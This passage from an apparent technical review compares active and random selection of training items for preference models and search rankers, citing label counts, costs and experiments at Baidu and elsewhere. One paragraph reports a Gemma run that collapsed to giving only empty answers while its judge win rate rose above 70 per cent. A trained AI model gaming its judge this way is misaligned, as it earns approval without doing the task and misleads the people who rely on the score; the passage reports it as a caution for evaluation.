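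The labels come from absolute ratings, but training uses only the order of the ratings. A pair with average scores of 4.5 and 4.25 gets the same label as a pair with 4.5 and 1. The experiment therefore shows how to choose pairs for comparison-based training, but not how well the selection rules would work for a model fitted to the scores.

The selection rules differ in how many answers the judge has to score. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The downstream figure is the average over four tests of language models trained by DPO. These tests cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. RewardBench 2 tests reward models trained separately on the same pairs.

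| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers scored per prompt | Downstream | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same large and small Qwen model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain order | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS: high against low sampled reward | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best of four random answers against one of the others | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
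| MaxMin: best against worst of all answers | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |

InfoMax, which selects purely by uncertainty, did worse than random selection downstream. It beat random selection on RewardBench 2 by 0.019, just below the 0.02 that *ActiveUltraFeedback* treats as significant. Reducing uncertainty about the reward was evidently not what helped most.

DRTS and DeltaUCB look for pairs with a large difference in quality. Suppose the reward model estimates a reward between 2.5 and 3.5 for answer A, between 1 and 4 for answer B, and between −2.3 and −1.7 for answer C. InfoMax picks A and B because either could be better. DeltaUCB picks B and C, whose rewards could differ by as much as 6.3. The researchers think such pairs give a less noisy training signal than two answers of similar quality. Two other rules from the bandit literature looked for the best answers and often paired two strong ones.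 They also did worse than random selection on both measures.

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB were better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. This selection required 10,000 to 20,000 scored answers instead of 120,000. Scoring four answers for each of the 60,000 prompts would take 240,000 scores, and MaxMin, which scores 30 answers per prompt, would take 1.8 million. DRTS scores only two answers per prompt, a fifteenth as many as MaxMin, but it matched or beat MaxMin downstream, and the two were level on RewardBench 2 within the margin of error.

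The saving was much smaller for reward models. They needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, a reduction of about a third if that dataset had 60,000 pairs. Random selection was also more competitive for reward models, which the researchers attribute to the diversity of random pairs. The fixed Qwen pair needs no scores and gave the best language models under DPO, but its pairs were too uniform to train a good reward model.

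The experiment saved no scoring, because the researchers had the judge score every answer beforehand so they could compare many rules. A developer using DRTS in practice could leave most answers unscored, but would still need to generate 30 per prompt to choose from. For 10,000 prompts, that means generating 300,000 answers and scoring 20,000. Random selection requires generating only the two answers per prompt that the judge will score, or 120,000 answers for 60,000 prompts.

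Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on who scores the answers. At Lambert's price of less than one cent for an AI label, scoring 100,000 fewer answers saves less than $1,000, and generating the extra answers could easily cost that much. At $7 for a rating from a human expert, the same reduction would save about $700,000. But nobody has shown that the sixfold to twelvefold saving holds when the ratings come from many inconsistent people instead of one consistent judge.

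### Graded search results

Relevance grades from web search provide a test with human ratings. The usual measure of a ranking is discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Each page has a gain that depends on its grade. DCG divides the gain of the page at position k by log₂(k + 1), then adds up the results for the top pages. A good page in first place therefore counts for more than the same page in fourth place.

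Long and colleagues proposed a selection rule based on this measure in 2010, called expected loss optimisation. It has four steps:

1. For each page, predict a probability for every possible grade.
2. Use these probabilities to work out which combinations of grades are plausible.
3. For each combination, calculate how much DCG the model's current order loses compared with the best order.
4. Average these losses, and request grades for the search query with the largest average.

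Suppose a search query has two pages and the gain equals the grade. Page A's grade is known to be 2, and page B's is equally likely to be 0 or 3. The model puts A first because its average grade is higher. If B's grade is 3, this order loses 0.37 points of DCG, so the expected loss is 0.18. If B's grade could only be 0 or 1, the model would still be uncertain about it, but the expected loss would be zero because A belongs first either way. The rule gives no weight to uncertainty that cannot change the order, much like the rules for undecided pairs.

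The original version required a ranker that predicts absolute grades. In *Active Query Selection for Learning Rankers*, Bilgic and Bennett (2012) adapted it to work with any ranker. They also found that selecting by DCG was more reliable than selecting by its normalised version, NDCG, even when NDCG was the final measure. NDCG divides DCG by the highest DCG possible for the search query, so a mistake counts as much on a search query with only mediocre pages as on one with excellent pages.

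Ten years later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested expected loss optimisation at the Chinese search company Baidu. Annotators graded 60 pages for each of 15,000 search queries on a five-level scale from "bad" to "perfect". The researchers set aside 1,000 search queries for evaluation and started training with 100 others chosen at random, then added 100 more in each of 20 rounds. Expected loss optimisation did well at first but fell behind random selection as the data grew. It favoured frequent search queries because they have more relevant pages and therefore more DCG to lose, but Baidu already handled these well.

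The researchers' own selection rule combines two scores: how uncertain the order of the pages is across nine versions of the ranker, and how widely the pages' predicted grades are spread. Used alone, the uncertainty score favoured rare search queries, for which almost every page is irrelevant. The combined rule improved DCG by 0.35 to 1.38 per cent over random selection with the same number of labels. The average gain fell from 0.78 to 0.43 per cent when the starting set was 500 random search queries.

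Much of this gain may arise because the ranker is trained on pairs of pages with different grades. A search query whose 60 pages are all irrelevant provides no such pairs, while one with 30 irrelevant and 30 relevant pages provides 900. From 1,000 search queries, the combined rule obtained 43 per cent more usable pairs than random selection. A model fitted directly to the grades can also learn from pages that all have the same grade, so it might benefit less from the rule.

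Baidu then tried the rule on 0.6 per cent of its live traffic. Annotators could label 500 search queries a day, or about 180,000 scores, with about 60 pages per query and at least six raters per page. The rule improved DCG by 0.05 to 0.35 per cent over random selection, but Wang and colleagues plotted only statistically significant improvements, so the typical gain may be smaller. They say that active selection saves the company millions of yuan a year, but do not report how many labels it saves.

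### When selected items cost more to label

Two training sets of the same size may take very different amounts of work to label. *Annotating Data for Fine-Tuning a Neural Ranker?* (Althammer, Zuccon and colleagues, 2023) measured this work for three kinds of neural search ranker. The training data came from MS MARCO, which has 530,000 training examples from web search, and TripClick, which has 680,000 health-related search queries. The researchers used existing labels to simulate an annotator reading down each query's results until the first relevant document. If that document is in tenth place, the query takes ten judgments but adds only one training example.

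One set of experiments compared random selection with three active rules, based on uncertainty, on disagreement between two rankers, and on diversity. None of the three was consistently better than random selection, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. An earlier study found that a judgment took 47.7 seconds on average, which costs about 67 cents at $50 an hour. In these experiments, labels cost far more than computing.

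By this measure, active selection often cost more than random selection, though it sometimes cost less. On the health data, one ranker needed 730,000 judgments (roughly $490,000) with the disagreement rule to match what it achieved with about 250,000 (roughly $170,000) under random selection. Another ranker needed 65,000 judgments with the uncertainty rule, compared with about 100,000 under random selection, but the advantage disappeared with more data.

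The extra annotation work may partly reflect how the work was counted. For random selection, the annotator read documents in the order given by BM25, an older search method based on matching words. For the active rules, the order after the first round came from the ranker being trained, which could place the relevant document further down. The uncertainty rule was also crude, since it picked documents whose scores were close to the average. The results are therefore stronger evidence against these particular rules than against active selection in general.

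Good subsets of the training data existed, but the active rules failed to find them. When the researchers trained the same ranker on different random sets of 1,000 examples, its NDCG ranged from 0.27 to 0.46. Some sets of 5,000 examples worked as well as sets of 10,000.

The study also gives a rough idea of how many extra labels it would take to produce an accuracy gain like Baidu's. When Althammer and colleagues doubled the number of random examples from 10,000 to 20,000, the NDCG of one ranker rose by 4.7 per cent. Around that training size, a gain of 1 per cent takes about 16 per cent more examples. A small improvement can therefore represent a useful saving in labels, although the figure will be different for Baidu's ranker and measure.

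### Where random selection is hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer negative result, for language models that generate their own training data. The model in training wrote several answers to each prompt, a judge compared selected pairs, and DPO updated the model. The active rule chose prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The prompts came from Anthropic's data on harmless and helpful answers and from UltraFeedback, and the models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

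The experiments measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. On the harmlessness prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection did better than active selection for all three models tested (86 against 79 per cent, 85 against 66, and 69 against 65). With Skywork, a strong reward model, as the judge, random selection did better for two of the three models (77 against 73 per cent, 61 against 62, and 74 against 73). Each figure is an average of three runs.

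Like DRTS and DeltaUCB, this rule favours large gaps, so differences between the answer pools probably contributed to the different outcome. *ActiveUltraFeedback* chose from the answers of 30 models of very different quality. Here all the answers to a prompt came from one model, so there were probably fewer large gaps to find. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are already so relevant to its training that a random sample is good enough.

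Active selection did make some fragile runs more stable. When a small Gemma model learned from a judge specialised in safety, its average accuracy on general tests fell by 9.6 points with random selection, but not with active selection. The standard deviation for random selection was 15.9 points over three runs, so the average probably reflects a collapse in one of them. In one such collapse, the model ended up giving only empty answers while its win rate rose above 70 per cent, so measuring only the judge's approval would have missed the failure.

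Active selection also took 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle instead of 9. This is a strong objection when an inexpensive AI judge supplies the labels. It matters little when people supply them, because even at $10 an hour for the processor, the extra time costs about 50 cents per cycle, much less than a single expert rating.

Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019) had earlier found a similar result in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, for questions of the form "Is x closer to y or to z?". They used the answers to place items on a map, starting with 2,000 random questions and repeatedly adding the 1,000 most uncertain ones until they had 10,000. This predicted the answers to other questions somewhat better than random selection did, but it did not improve the classification or clustering of the items. Their uncertainty estimates were well calibrated, so bad estimates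 do not explain the lack of improvement. They advise practitioners to ask as many random questions as possible.

Together, the experiments suggest that random selection is hardest to beat when the pool already covers the feature space evenly, the items are similar in quality, or the developer has a large budget. It also does well when the active rule keeps choosing one unusual kind of item, as the uncertainty rule did with rare search queries at Baidu.

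For a linear model, a developer can check the first of these conditions before buying any ratings by computing the largest variance factor under uniform sampling and dividing it by d, the number of features. In an infinite pool like the one in Dope's rating experiment, the ratio is 1 and no design can reduce the worst-case variance. In the example with one rare feature among 100 prompts, the ratio is 34, but the optimal design there improves the worst case and not the average.

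### A fair test with human ratings

None of these experiments compares active with random selection for a preference model fitted directly to people's ratings of language-model answers. Dope's ratings were simulated, the scores in *ActiveUltraFeedback* came from a language model, and Baidu's human grades were converted to pairs before training. A test that did make this comparison would have to avoid several problems that weaken the existing experiments.

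The pool should resemble what a developer would collect, including near-duplicates and garbled answers. Baidu's offline pool contained equal numbers of search queries from ten frequency classes, which made it more balanced than real traffic and may have helped random selection. Raters should not know which rule chose an item. The researchers should also assign raters to items at random, because otherwise one rule might get the more generous raters.

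The researchers should train the same kind of model on both sets of ratings, with settings fixed before anyone sees the test results. The test items should be a random sample that other people have rated. Since the main advantage of ratings is measuring the level of quality, the researchers should report the error in rating points as well as the share of pairs in the right order. They should also repeat the whole procedure many times, because a single comparison could be misleading, as shown by the range from 0.27 to 0.46 in Althammer and colleagues' random sets.

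Comparisons should include raters' time, since the answers the model is most uncertain about may also be the longest or most technical. If an active selection rule needs 30 per cent fewer ratings but each takes 50 per cent longer, total rating time rises by 5 per cent. The total should also include the ratings used for the starting set and for tuning the rule.

Such a test needs a lot of data. Suppose two models order 10 per cent of the test pairs differently, and one model is one percentage point more accurate than the other. The test needs about 4,000 independent pairs for this difference to be twice its standard error, and more to allow for variation between training runs. If the pairs share no answers, 4,000 pairs require 8,000 ratings, which cost about $57,000 at the earlier estimate for expert raters. Halving a budget of 10,000 ratings would save about $36,000, so the test would pay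 for itself only if developers used the result in more than one project.
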